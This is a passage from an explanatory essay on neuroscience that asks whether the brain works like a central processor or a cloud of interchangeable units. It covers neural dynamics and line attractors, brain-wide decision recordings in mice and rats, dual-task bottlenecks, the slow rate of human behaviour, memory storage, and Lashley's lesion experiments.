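The two-neuron network also ignores some inputs this way. Equal input to both neurons pushes its state off the line, and the state then returns to where it was. But the network's connections fix which inputs it ignores, whereas in the trained network the cue changed this from trial to trial without altering any connection strength. The trained network can therefore do the kind of switching that Brette's account of programs seemed to leave out, although only between two tasks.

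The evidence that monkeys do it this way is suggestive but incomplete. For colour in monkey F, Mante and colleagues could not rule out early blocking. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found that two kinds of model fitted prefrontal recordings equally well. In one, the cue changed the dynamics inside the area, and in the other it slightly changed the inputs. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains why measuring the inputs alone won't settle this. A large change in an input may have no effect on the choice if the dynamics discard the part that changed, while a small change in the right direction can have a large effect. The paper's own data count against early blocking, but it also lists several studies in favour.

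### Can a monkey run its activity backwards?

In all these experiments, the researchers recorded neural activity and inferred the rules behind it. A trajectory might still be a habit that the animal could drop if it had a reason to. Experimenters can check this with a brain-computer interface, because they decide which patterns of activity move the cursor and where they move it.

In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues used this method to test whether manifolds limit learning. They first measured which combinations of activity a monkey's motor cortex normally produced, then changed how activity moved the cursor so that controlling it well required different combinations. As Vyas and colleagues recount, the monkeys adapted within a few hours if the new solution lay within the old manifold, but had much more trouble if it lay outside. A later analysis showed that even the successful monkeys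 had mostly reused old patterns for new purposes.

Emily Oby and colleagues then asked whether the order of the patterns is also hard to change. A pendulum shows why it might be. If we plot a swinging pendulum's position to the right and its velocity upwards, the plot always runs clockwise, because position increases when velocity is positive. We cannot make it trace the same loop anticlockwise. If neural circuits impose an order in a similar way, an animal should be unable to reverse it even for a reward.

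Researchers showed rhesus monkeys their own neural activity live, as a cursor on a screen. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) describes tasks in which the cursor had to follow the natural course of the activity, and others in which it had to go backwards or sideways. The monkeys could see what they had to do and were rewarded for doing it, but they failed to reverse the sequence of activity even after extended practice. Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, calls the sequences "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale" in Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, from Carnegie Mellon University.

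This is stronger evidence than a recording of monkeys that had no reason to change their neural activity. But the monkeys had limited time to learn. Oby and colleagues found in 2019 that monkeys could produce patterns outside the old manifold if they had several days to learn, so longer training might let them change the order of the patterns too. In her commentary on the new result, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) compares it to a tennis player whose serve stops improving after hours of practice. She suggests that the dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. The experiment doesn't show whether the constraint lies in the connections within motor cortex or in the signals that reach it. It also doesn't show that the order serves a purpose, since a circuit could have one-way paths that contribute nothing to the task.

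### How many dimensions does the activity have?

A second objection is to the claim that activity stays near a manifold with few dimensions. Laboratory monkeys repeat the same few dozen reaches thousands of times. If the task varies in only a few ways, and activity changes smoothly with the task, then the recordings must have few dimensions, however many the brain can use. In 2017, Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues made this argument precise by calculating an upper limit on the number of dimensions from the range of the task and the smoothness of the responses. Some recordings from reaching monkeys came close to this limit, so their low dimensionality could come from the experiment as much as from the brain.

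In a less restricted experiment in 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 photographs, each twice, while recording about 10,000 neurons in visual cortex. They used the repeats to separate responses to the photographs from random variation. The variance in these responses fell off gradually across dimensions, with the hundredth holding roughly a hundredth as much as the first, so no small set of dimensions held nearly all of it. If the nth dimension held exactly 1/n as much variance as the first, across 2,800 dimensions, the first ten would contain about a third of the total and the first hundred about 60%.

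One reply is that a visual area has to reflect the many ways photographs differ, while motor cortex has to drive a limited number of muscles. Stringer's results fit this, because the variance fell off faster when the images were simplified to have fewer dimensions. But if this reply is right, so is the objection that dimensionality depends on what the animal is seeing or doing.

Another reply is that principal components are straight directions, and a simple curved shape may need many of them. If each of 100 neurons fires only for a narrow range of compass headings, the population's state travels around a closed loop as the animal turns, and a single number gives its position. But the loop bends through so many directions that no plane comes close to containing it. A few underlying variables can therefore produce high dimensionality in Stringer's sense, though it would be surprising if a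 handful were enough to account for the responses to 2,800 photographs.

The dynamical approach doesn't require low dimensionality, since the equation for two neurons also applies to 10,000, but high dimensionality makes it much harder to use. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) estimates that recordings of thousands of neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at one instant, but that predicting its trajectory over several seconds may take millions. A recording of a few hundred cells leaves out much of the system, even when the recorded activity lies neatly on a plane.

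### Dynamics and information transformation

Researchers who take the information-transformation view study what a population's activity conveys about the world and how the next stage changes the form of that information, while those who take the dynamical view study what makes the activity change. The equation for the two-neuron network can describe both. If all the connections in W are zero, each neuron follows its outside input with a short delay, like a stage in a chain. If the outside input is zero, the activity depends only on where it started. The first tenth of a second of vision is close to the first case. The preparation and launch of a reach are closer to the second, though the work on the thalamus shows that the input never entirely stops. Most of the brain probably lies in between because, as Newsome tells Stanford HAI, an area that sends signals to another nearly always gets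 signals back.

The two views differ most in how they treat time. An algorithm such as long division specifies the order of the steps but not their duration, and it gives the same answer at any speed. In the two-neuron network, an input that lasts twice as long produces twice the difference. Monaco, Rajan and Hwang (2021), in *A brain basis of dynamical intelligence for AI and computational neuroscience*, argue that timing matters to an animal as much as order does, since acting at the wrong moment can be as deadly as doing the wrong thing. A 2018 experiment by Jing Wang and colleagues, which Vyas and colleagues describe, shows what the dynamical view adds. Monkeys had to wait for a shorter or longer interval before moving. Activity in their frontal cortex followed similar paths in both cases, but at different speeds, and the level of a steady input from the thalamus varied with the interval.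 A decoder could have read the elapsed time from this activity without revealing what set the speed.

Some supporters of the dynamical view hope to avoid asking what neurons represent, which may work for motor cortex but works less well for decisions. Activity in motor cortex has to produce a movement and need not describe one, and Churchland and colleagues write that in a dynamical system neurons display tuning "only incidentally". In their study of decisions, Mante and colleagues found their motion and colour axes by checking which patterns of activity varied with the motion and colour of the dots, which is a tuning curve for a population. Without those labels, their result would be that a point moved along a line, with no way to tell that the monkey was making a decision.

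In terms of information, the two-neuron network encodes the balance of evidence in the difference between its neurons' activities, which a later neuron can recover by subtraction. This doesn't explain why the difference persists, or why it would fade within seconds if the self-connections dropped to 0.45. In terms of dynamics, the network has a line attractor and integrates the difference between its inputs. This explains why the difference in activity persists, but not what it represents. The same equations could describe a circuit that holds the eyes in place, and only the network's connections with the rest of the brain and the world make the difference in activity a record of evidence or an eye position. The two descriptions are compatible, and a neuroscientist needs both to explain a decision.

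### Neurons or spaces?

A related dispute is about whether to explain thinking by individual neurons and their connections or by the activity of whole populations. In 2021 David Barack, who had defended neural codes against Brette, and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named the two positions Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. Charles Sherrington had explained reflexes by tracing connections between nerve cells. A Sherringtonian explains a decision by describing what particular neurons do to their inputs and which neurons they pass the result to. A Hopfieldian explains it by movement within a space of population activity, or by transformations from one space to another.

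This division differs from the one between dynamics and information. Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldians but still insist on representations. They also set a high standard for them, requiring that a true representation of an aeroplane be able to occur when no aeroplane is in sight, as when someone plans a trip.

One of Barack and Krakauer's examples is a memory task in which monkeys had to remember two pictures in order. When the monkeys made mistakes, activity in their prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions than when they were right. The difference came from neurons that respond to combinations, such as a certain picture in a certain position. These neurons help in the same way as the AND unit in the McCulloch-Pitts network for "A or B, but not both". A single threshold unit can't solve that task from A and B alone, but it can if the AND unit's output is added as a third dimension.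 Barack and Krakauer argue that the number of dimensions is a property of the population, not of any single neuron, so a Sherringtonian cannot use it to explain the monkeys' mistakes.

Sherringtonians can answer that the extra dimension exists because of the AND unit's particular connections. Barack and Krakauer accept this but treat it as a secondary explanation. In their view, neurons and wiring explain the space, and the space explains the thinking. Similarly, a ball's molecules explain its hardness, and its hardness and speed explain why it breaks a window.

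The two-neuron network shows what such a ranking can miss. A Sherringtonian would say that each neuron excites itself and inhibits the other, and give the strengths. A Hopfieldian would say that the state settles on a line and that evidence moves it along that line. In a second network, the neurons inhibit each other with strength −1 and do not excite themselves. It has the same line attractor, and the same input again leaves a difference of 1. The sum decays twice as fast, but someone who looked only at the line could not tell the networks apart. If a drug halved the inhibition, however, the stored difference would fade with a time constant of 400 milliseconds in the first network and 200 in the second.

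Eye-movement researchers have faced this problem. Newsome says that several theories could explain how the brain holds the eyes in place, and that finding the right one required mapping in detail how the cells connect. The Sherringtonian description has the opposite weakness. It is short and clear for two neurons, but someone could read a list of a million connections without noticing that they form a line attractor.

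The two kinds of explanation seem to conflict only when someone claims that one always comes first. Vyas and colleagues' equation includes both, with the circuit and its inputs on one side and the change in the population's state on the other. In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) organised a debate about how to combine the two, with speakers including Barack, Krakauer and the neuroscientist Tatiana Engel.

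Engel and Christopher Langdon have a method that partly achieves this. In work published in 2025, they assumed that a small circuit underlies the activity of a large population. Its nodes represent things like the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice. The nodes influence each other much as the two neurons do, and each recorded neuron reflects a mixture of them. The method estimates this mixture and the connections between the nodes at the same time. Langdon and Engel first tried it on artificial networks trained to choose by colour or motion, and found that the nodes for the cue inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant evidence. When they used the small circuit to decide how to change the large network's connections, the network's choices changed as predicted.

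Langdon and Engel found similar suppression of irrelevant evidence in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task, which is hard to reconcile with the mechanism that Mante and colleagues proposed. Knowing the trajectories was not enough to determine how the circuit works. In Langdon and Engel's circuit, one neuron can contribute to several nodes, and a node cannot be seen under a microscope, so the circuit is not a wiring diagram in Sherrington's sense either.

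## The brain as a single central processor

In most of the decision experiments described so far, researchers studied one brain region, which they chose because earlier work pointed to it. Such an experiment can show that a region carries a decision signal, but not that other regions lack one. The single-CPU picture needs a stronger test because it implies that everything relevant to a choice converges on one centre. This centre is also supposed to work serially, fetch memories from elsewhere and send out commands.

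### A decision recorded across the whole brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a large collaboration of neuroscientists, tested the first claim by having 12 laboratories train mice on the same task and record from almost everywhere in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes the results for 139 mice. Each mouse had its front paws on a small wheel in front of a screen. A striped patch appeared on the left or right, and the mouse had to turn the wheel to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drink of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

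The patch ranged from full contrast to invisible. Even when it was invisible, the mouse could do better than chance, because the patch was on one side 80% of the time for a stretch of 20 to 100 trials before the more likely side switched without warning. The mice were right on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those where the patch was invisible.

The researchers inserted Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites, 699 times on a grid that covered 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units. A unit is a group of spikes that software attributes to one source, though the spikes often come from several neurons. Only 75,708 units passed strict checks as well-isolated single neurons. The main results come from 62,857 of those, in the 201 regions with enough data.

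Angelaki and colleagues analysed the recordings in four ways, each with a different weakness:

- Decoding, applied to one region at a time, is sensitive but easily confused. Mice usually turn the right way, so a region that reflects only the choice will also seem to reflect the patch.
- Single-neuron tests compare trials that differ in one respect only, such as the same patch but opposite choices. This removes the confusion but can miss weak signals spread over many cells.
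- Trajectory analysis pools a region's neurons from all the mice and measures how far apart the population's paths in state space run for, say, left and right choices. It also shows when the paths separate.
- An encoding model predicts each neuron's activity from the events of the trial, then leaves out one event to see how much worse the prediction gets. It measures the size of an effect but gives no yes or no for a region.

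The first three give these counts, out of 201 regions:

| Signal | Decoding | Single neurons | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Choice, just before the wheel moves | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 | 200 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | not tested | not tested |

Once the researchers had controlled for everything else, about 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the patch and 4% varied with the coming choice. In most regions, though, more than half the neurons varied with some movement of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue.

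The choice signals are the ones that matter for the single-CPU picture, and they appeared in 120 regions even in the single-neuron tests. They were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker in much of the cortex, where most people would look for a central processor. The analysis stopped at the first movement, so the signals could not have come from the feel of the wheel turning. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in the thalamus and several areas of cortex. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour.

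That seems too strong a claim to base on recordings alone, because a signal found in one region may have been made in another. If one region made the decision and sent the result to all the others, the probes would pick up choice signals all over the brain. Reward signals can mislead in the same way. Water makes a mouse lick, and after a reward many regions oscillated together about ten times a second, in step with the licking. Reward signals in nearly 200 regions therefore don't show that each region works out whether the mouse has received water.

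### What the mice expected

A companion study of the same task is harder to reconcile with a single central processor. If one region made the decision, it could hold the mouse's expectation about the next patch and combine it with the visual evidence when that arrived, so the visual areas would not need the expectation. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for the expectation in about the last half-second before the patch appeared, when there was nothing to see and the wheel was nearly still.

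The researchers first calculated what an ideal observer would expect from the trials so far, then tried to decode that expectation from activity in each region. They succeeded in 73 of 242 regions, or 30%. When they added a second kind of recording and a stricter statistical correction, 24% remained. The regions included frontal and motor areas, but also primary visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. On trials with an invisible patch, the decoded expectation predicted which way the mouse would turn.

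A mouse that expects the patch on the left might lean or look that way, so the neurons might reflect only its posture or gaze. Findling and colleagues therefore used video to estimate how much of the expectation they could read from the animal's body and eyes, subtracted that part, and could still decode the rest from the brain. The mice's expectation resembled a running average of their last five or six choices, which is slightly worse than the ideal calculation but much simpler.

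Findling and colleagues also examined which way the expectation travelled, using Granger analysis, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's present activity. Influence seemed to run both ways between the cortex and deeper regions, and from higher areas back to early visual ones, with more closed loops than chance would produce. A third region that drives the other two can produce a false result, so the loops are likely but not certain. If they are real, an expectation affects the visual signal well before that signal is used in a decision, and the two don't combine at a single point.

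*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) found that small groups of neurons in most areas of the mouse brain added up visual evidence, but only after the mice had learned what the evidence meant for their actions. This suggests that the activity was not just a visual signal spreading from the eyes, which would presumably have been present before the learning. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) found more division of labour in mice judging tones. The sound could be decoded selectively from auditory cortex, and the choice selectively from a motor area. Both results are evidence against a single area that does everything, although the second is compatible with a single area making the final choice.

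### Recording many regions at the same moment

Researchers need to record many regions in the same animal at once to find out whether one region leads. The International Brain Laboratory mostly used two probes at a time, so it compared timing using averages across different mice. In *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, Bondy, Charlton and colleagues implanted eight probes in each of three rats and recorded from up to 20 regions simultaneously, typically capturing about 2,900 units.

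The rats heard a stream of clicks on each side and earned a reward for choosing the side with more clicks. For each region, the researchers found the weighted sum of activity that best predicted the choice and tracked it through each trial. This sum, which they call the region's decision variable, drifts up as the rat comes to favour the right and down as it comes to favour the left.

Decision variables in all regions will rise together if the regions all respond to the same clicks, so a correlation between them proves little. In some sessions, Bondy and colleagues therefore played only 54 fixed sequences of clicks, many times each. They grouped the trials with the same clicks and the same final choice, then subtracted each group's average from its trials. This left the variation specific to each trial, such as a moment when the rat leaned toward choosing left for no external reason. If separate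 circuits were reaching decisions independently, these variations would be unrelated across regions.

The wobbles were about as large as the average signal, and the regions shared them. One principal component accounted for 40% of the variance across regions, almost four times as much as the next, which was no larger than noise would produce. Bondy and colleagues saw no sign of the two competing processes that some researchers had proposed, in which each half of the brain gathers evidence for one side.

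Three regions led the rest by about 50 milliseconds. Two are in the frontal cortex, one of them primary motor cortex, and the third is in the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps select actions. The researchers also used a model to estimate when the rat made up its mind, which it often did before the clicks ended. They could detect this moment on 48% of trials in motor cortex, more often than in any other region, and on average about 100 milliseconds earlier. After that moment, clicks no longer affected the choice, and the regions' decision variables stopped growing and became much less correlated.

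This is probably the best neural evidence for something like a centre. There was one decision process, a group of three regions led it, and the commitment appeared first in one of them, motor cortex. But no region detectably led the other two while the decision was forming. The three are connected in loops, so a signal could go round them without starting in any one. Bondy and colleagues point out that motor cortex also had the strongest commitment signal and that the model detects strong signals sooner, which may explain some of its apparent lead. They also did not record the superior colliculus, which helps steer the eyes and head, or the parts of the midbrain and hindbrain where Angelaki and colleagues found some of the strongest choice signals. A region outside the recordings could lead all three.

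### Can coordination replace a centre?

A single decision process does not have to occur in one place. In the two-neuron network, the balance of evidence was the difference between the two neurons' activity, so neither neuron contained it alone. Whole brain regions could share a decision in a similar way.

Suppose region 1 has evidence that favours the right by 3 (+3), and region 2 has evidence that favours the left by 1 (−1). Every 10 milliseconds, each region's value moves a tenth of the way towards the other's current value. Neither region passes its evidence to a third.

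| Time | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 ms | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| 50 ms | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 ms | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The values in both regions approach 1, the average of their starting values, so both regions end up favouring the right. A central processor that collected all the evidence and weighed it equally would have reached the same answer. Someone who recorded the two regions would find one shared decision variable. If region 1 received new evidence first, its value would also change first, even though it has no more control over the decision than region 2.

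In the heart, for example, thousands of cells set the rhythm together. They synchronize each beat by influencing one another electrically, without one cell that keeps time for the rest. When many neurons together favor one option, a brain also needs some way to stop weighing the alternatives and act. Circuits that inhibit each other can do this, because once activity for one option gets far enough ahead, it suppresses activity for the others.

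Coordination does not explain how the regions start working on the right task. In the example, the connections already suit the task. A rat needs weeks of training to learn such a task, but a person can hear "press the left key for a high tone" and do it a moment later. Something must quickly change which signals influence which actions. This change is closer than coordination to what a computer's control circuits do, and it provides the best behavioural evidence for the single-CPU picture.

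### Doing two things at once

People are bad at choosing two responses at once. In the standard experiment, a person might press a key to report whether a tone is high or low, and say a word to report the colour of a light. Both responses are quick if the light comes long after the tone. If it comes almost immediately after, the response to the light is delayed, while the response to the tone hardly changes. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* notes that it occurs even when the two tasks use different senses and different muscles, so it can't simply be that the eyes or hands are busy.

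The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, selecting a response and carrying it out. Suppose these stages take 100, 150 and 100 milliseconds, so that either task alone takes 350. Suppose also that the light comes on 50 milliseconds after the tone, and that the person can select only one response at a time. The person has perceived the light 150 milliseconds after the tone, but is still selecting the response to the tone until 250. Selection of the response to the light therefore starts 100 milliseconds late, and that response takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. If the light comes on at least 150 milliseconds after the tone, there is no delay.

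A dim light that takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive should normally delay the response by 50 milliseconds. But if this explanation is right, the dimness should add no delay when the light closely follows the tone, because the extra time falls within the wait. Harold Pashler and James Johnston found this pattern in 1989, which is strong evidence that perception continues in parallel while a later stage of processing has to wait.

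People also take in information in parallel but use it in turns when both judgements concern one object. In *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition*, people judged the colour and motion of a patch of dots. When the dots appeared very briefly, people were as accurate judging both features as judging one, so they must have taken in the two together. The information then entered the two decisions in turns, which suggests that a temporary store held the information about one feature while the person used the information about the other.

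Not everyone accepts that the brain has to work this way. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes theories in which people do the tasks one after the other as a strategy. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes others in which two tasks can share the limited capacity for response selection, so that both run slowly at once. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that after several sessions of practice, some people could do two simple tasks together almost as well as separately, although *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* calls the bottleneck "virtually invincible". Practice might shorten the queued stage until the delay is too small to notice, or it might create a direct route that avoids the queue.

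Brain scans roughly locate the queue. The same paper on attentional bottlenecks links it to activity in prefrontal cortex, towards the sides of the head. The ultrafast scans, which took about five images a second, showed the two tasks passing one at a time through a network of frontal and parietal areas, while the earlier sensory stages ran largely in parallel. This network is more central than anything in the mouse recordings, but it includes several widely separated areas. The scans show that these areas are active for each task in turn, but not that any one area makes the choice alone.

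*The Brain's Router* presents a computer model that could explain the queue without a central processor. In the model, many specialised processors run in parallel, and a set of router neurons can connect them in new combinations for new tasks. In simulations with two tasks, the sensory processors work simultaneously, but the routers can set up only one connection at a time, so the second task waits. The model reproduces the human delays, with each step taking between 100 and 500 milliseconds.

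The two-region example suggests why such a queue might be useful. The regions agree because each pulls the other towards it. If one were working on the tone and the other on the light, the same connections would blend two unrelated answers. Parts that have to agree may therefore need to take one question at a time.

The router is still a kind of centre, connecting processors as Bergson's telephone exchange connected callers, so it gives some support to the single-CPU picture. But a von Neumann machine does its arithmetic in the processor, whereas in this model the recognising and moving happen in the parts that the router connects.

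### Ten bits per second

A second argument for a central processor starts from how little people do with what they perceive. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. Its main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

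People are slow at taking in information as well as at moving their fingers. Champions at memorising playing cards can study a shuffled pack for under 13 seconds and recall the order five minutes later. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so they memorise about 226 bits, or roughly 18 bits a second. The activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits a second to about 50.

The senses take in far more information than the typist produces. A single cone, one of the photoreceptors used in daylight, can transmit an estimated 270 bits a second. An eye has 6 million cones, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, more than a hundred million times the typist's output. One neuron in the cortex, firing a few spikes a second, transmits about as much as the typist does.

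The comparison needs care because the two figures count different things. The figure for the eye includes every change in the light that a cone can signal. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure for typing includes only differences that change the text, so pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, who studied the thalamus and skilled reaching in mice, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. A person walking constantly adjusts dozens of muscles to keep from falling, and a count of deliberate choices leaves out those adjustments.

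The rate may not be a fixed limit either. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) measured how much unexpected information people used when following a target, and found that it increased with the difficulty of the task. People apparently put in as much effort as the task demanded. The exact figure of 10 bits per second therefore matters less than Zheng and Meister's wider observation that deliberate thought goes one step at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, consider possible moves in sequence, although examining many at once would be a huge advantage.

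A single slow processor would explain this, but Zheng and Meister could not find one. They write that a neural resource can't explain the bottleneck until it has been identified, and that there are no convincing proposals. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely cause. A realistic model of a simple decision circuit needs only 2,000, so hundreds of copies would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

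One explanation they consider starts with movement. The first animals with nervous systems had to steer towards food and away from danger, and an animal can go in only one direction at a time. If thinking later took over the same machinery, it may have inherited the same restriction. This is speculative, and it doesn't identify the circuit responsible. But it does show that the demands of acting can lead to a single stream of output, whatever produces it. Many parts can produce one output without any of them being in charge, as jurors do when they reach a verdict.

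The brain's low serial rate also makes it a poor match for a computer. A computer's processor can do so much work serially because each step takes less than a billionth of a second, while the brain's serial stage manages perhaps two to ten steps a second. Von Neumann's argument about the retina applies here too: with so few serial steps, most of the work has to happen in parallel, before or after the serial stage.

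### Does the brain keep its memory somewhere else?

In a von Neumann machine, a number stored in memory does nothing until the processor fetches it. If synaptic strengths hold the brain's memories, as most neuroscientists think, nothing has to fetch them. For example, a neuron might make a dog salivate when its total input reaches 1. Food provides an input of 1, and a bell provides 0.3. After the bell and the food have come together many times, the bell's synapse has strengthened to 1, and the bell alone is enough. The strength of that synapse is the memory of the pairing. The neuron multiplies each signal from the bell by that strength, so it uses the memory in the same step that processes the signal.

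Gallistel, who defended neural codes against Brette, thinks this account is badly incomplete. In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), he and the computer scientist Adam King argued roughly as follows:

1. Animals remember quantities such as distances. A Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds and finds many of them months later.
2. They combine these quantities in calculations that they could not have prepared for, such as finding the way from wherever they are now to a place they remember.
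3. There are far too many possible combinations for the brain to have a ready-made circuit for each.
4. So the brain must store each quantity in a form that any calculation can retrieve, much as a computer retrieves a number by its address.
5. A synapse can't do this. Its strength reflects how often two events occurred together, how far apart they were and much else, and nobody can recover several quantities from one number.

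The fifth step is right about a single synapse, but not necessarily about thousands working together. The fourth step is also open to doubt. In Hopfield's networks, part of a memory retrieves the rest, so the sight of a particular tree could bring back the position of the seeds beneath it without any address. It is less clear how that position could then be used in a calculation the network had never done before, and supporters of synaptic memory have not fully explained this.

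Synapses have more than enough room to store what a person learns. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to estimate a capacity of around 50 terabytes. A person who memorised at champion speed, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. But Gallistel objects to the form in which synapses would store a quantity, and spare capacity does not resolve that.

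Gallistel has some experimental support. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets. They stimulated the fibres leading to a cell with a steady train of pulses, followed after a fixed interval by a second signal, of the kind that a puff of air to the eye normally triggers. After a few hours the cell responded to the steady train with a pause timed to the interval. Because every pulse in the train was alike, stronger or weaker synapses do not easily explain the timing of the pause. Gallistel takes this as evidence that the cell stored the interval inside itself, perhaps in a molecule.

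Even if he is right, the ferret experiment does not support the idea that the brain separates memory from processing as a von Neumann machine does, because the same cell stored the interval and produced the timed response. The experiment challenges a different idea, that memories are stored in synapses.

Research on the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, raises a different difficulty for the idea of an addressable store. Information about an animal's location appears to be spread across many hippocampal cells rather than held in one slot per location, even though some of them, called place cells, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2020 Fabio Stefanini, Stefano Fusi and colleagues recorded hundreds of hippocampal cells in freely moving mice and decoded the animals' position, direction and speed. Cells that did not qualify as place cells still helped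 to reveal where the mouse was, especially in combination with others, and a cell's own tuning only partly predicted how much it contributed. Decoding got worse when the researchers disrupted the correlations between cells, so some of the information was in the joint pattern.

This rules out a simple scheme with one item in each neuron. It doesn't rule out every kind of address, since computers can also use addresses to find a file spread over several disks. The mouse experiment also concerned the animals' current location, and remembering a place may work differently. The third claim of the single-CPU picture is clearly wrong for learned skills and associations, where the same circuit both learns and acts. The evidence against it is weaker for remembered facts and quantities, mainly because nobody has shown in detail how a brain uses a stored number in a new calculation.

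### Who gives the orders?

The spinal cord can produce some movements without commands from the cortex, which contradicts the remaining claim, that the rest of the nervous system only carries out commands from the centre. When someone touches a hot pan, circuits in the spinal cord start to pull the hand away before the cortex can respond. Cats can still walk on a treadmill after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the cortex, because circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm of the steps.

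Decisions are harder to fit into this picture than these jobs, which the centre could be delegating as routine work, as a computer's processor leaves some work to the circuits in a disk drive. Angelaki and colleagues found that parts of the hindbrain thought only to carry out movements also responded to the side the patch was on, even after they allowed for the mouse's choice. They infer that these regions take part in every phase of the decision, though the recordings can't show how much the regions contribute.

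Higher brain regions have a good deal of control over lower ones. A cook carrying a hot dish can often resist the reflex to let go long enough to reach the table. But lower regions can also override higher ones. If someone tries to hold their breath indefinitely, brainstem circuits will make them breathe within a few minutes at most.

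## The brain as a cloud of interchangeable units

If no part of the brain controls the rest, perhaps any part can perform any function. The American psychologist Karl Lashley came close to this view in the 1920s after removing pieces of cortex from many rats, and his results are still the best evidence for it.

### Lashley's rats

In experiments published in 1929, Lashley destroyed different amounts of cortex in different places, then had the rats learn mazes with one, three or eight blind alleys. *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, a 1933 follow-up by Lashley and Wiley, lists the correlation between the amount of cortex destroyed and the rats' errors as 0.30 for the simplest maze, 0.65 for the middle one and 0.86 for the hardest, where 1 would be a perfect match. The place of the damage seemed to matter much less. Equal amounts of destruction in different areas slowed learning about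 equally, with an average deviation of 13%.

Lashley drew two principles from this (Thomas, 1970, *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*). Mass action means the loss depends on how much cortex is gone, not on which part. Equipotentiality means one area can take over the work of another, especially in the association areas, which are neither purely sensory nor purely motor.

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, called memory "a property of the total mass of tissue". He compared activity in the cortex to letters moving across an electric sign, where no lamp belongs to any one letter. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley even speculated that behaviour would hardly change if someone sliced off the cortex, turned it 180 degrees and let the cut fibres reconnect at random.

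The follow-up used 127 operated rats and mazes with up to 16 blind alleys. The correlation between lesion size and errors averaged 0.72, so size mattered, but it left much of the variation in errors unexplained. On the longest maze, one rat that had lost 20% of its cortex made 6,050 errors, while another that had lost 23.5% made only 161. Rats differ in ability, and these two had also lost different parts of the cortex.

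### Why a maze can hide specialised parts

Lashley's own work on vision doesn't fit his principles. Lashley and Wiley list tests in which rats' ability to tell visual patterns apart depended on whether one critical area had survived. The amount of visual cortex destroyed made no difference.

In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter suggested that mazes might be different because a rat can use sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements to run them. Suppose a rat uses five kinds of cue, each handled by a different fifth of the cortex, and makes 20 extra errors for each cue it loses. Removing any one fifth then adds 20 errors, and removing any two adds 40. This is the pattern Lashley found, even though in this example no fifth can do another's work. A task that requires only sight would reveal the specialization, because the rat would fail completely without the fifth that handles sight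 but perform normally without any one of the others.

Lashley knew that his task was hard to interpret. In private notes quoted in *The Influence of "Background Theories"*, he wrote that researchers were hardly closer to analysing how a rat learns a maze than how a person learns calculus. Late in life he joked that the evidence on where memories are stored implied that "learning just is not possible", as W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts.

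Thomas went back to Lashley's figures for rats that had learned the eight-alley maze before their operations. Among 13 rats that had lost 12 to 15% of their cortex, the five with damage towards the back, in the parietal and occipital regions, made significantly more errors afterwards. Four with little or no damage there did not, and the other four, which had parietal damage combined with damage elsewhere, also got worse. Rats that had lost less than 5% of their cortex in the same region were unaffected, so the size of the loss mattered too. Although these groups are tiny, losses of similar size had different effects depending on their location, even in the data from which Lashley derived the principle.

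### Two patients and some pebbles

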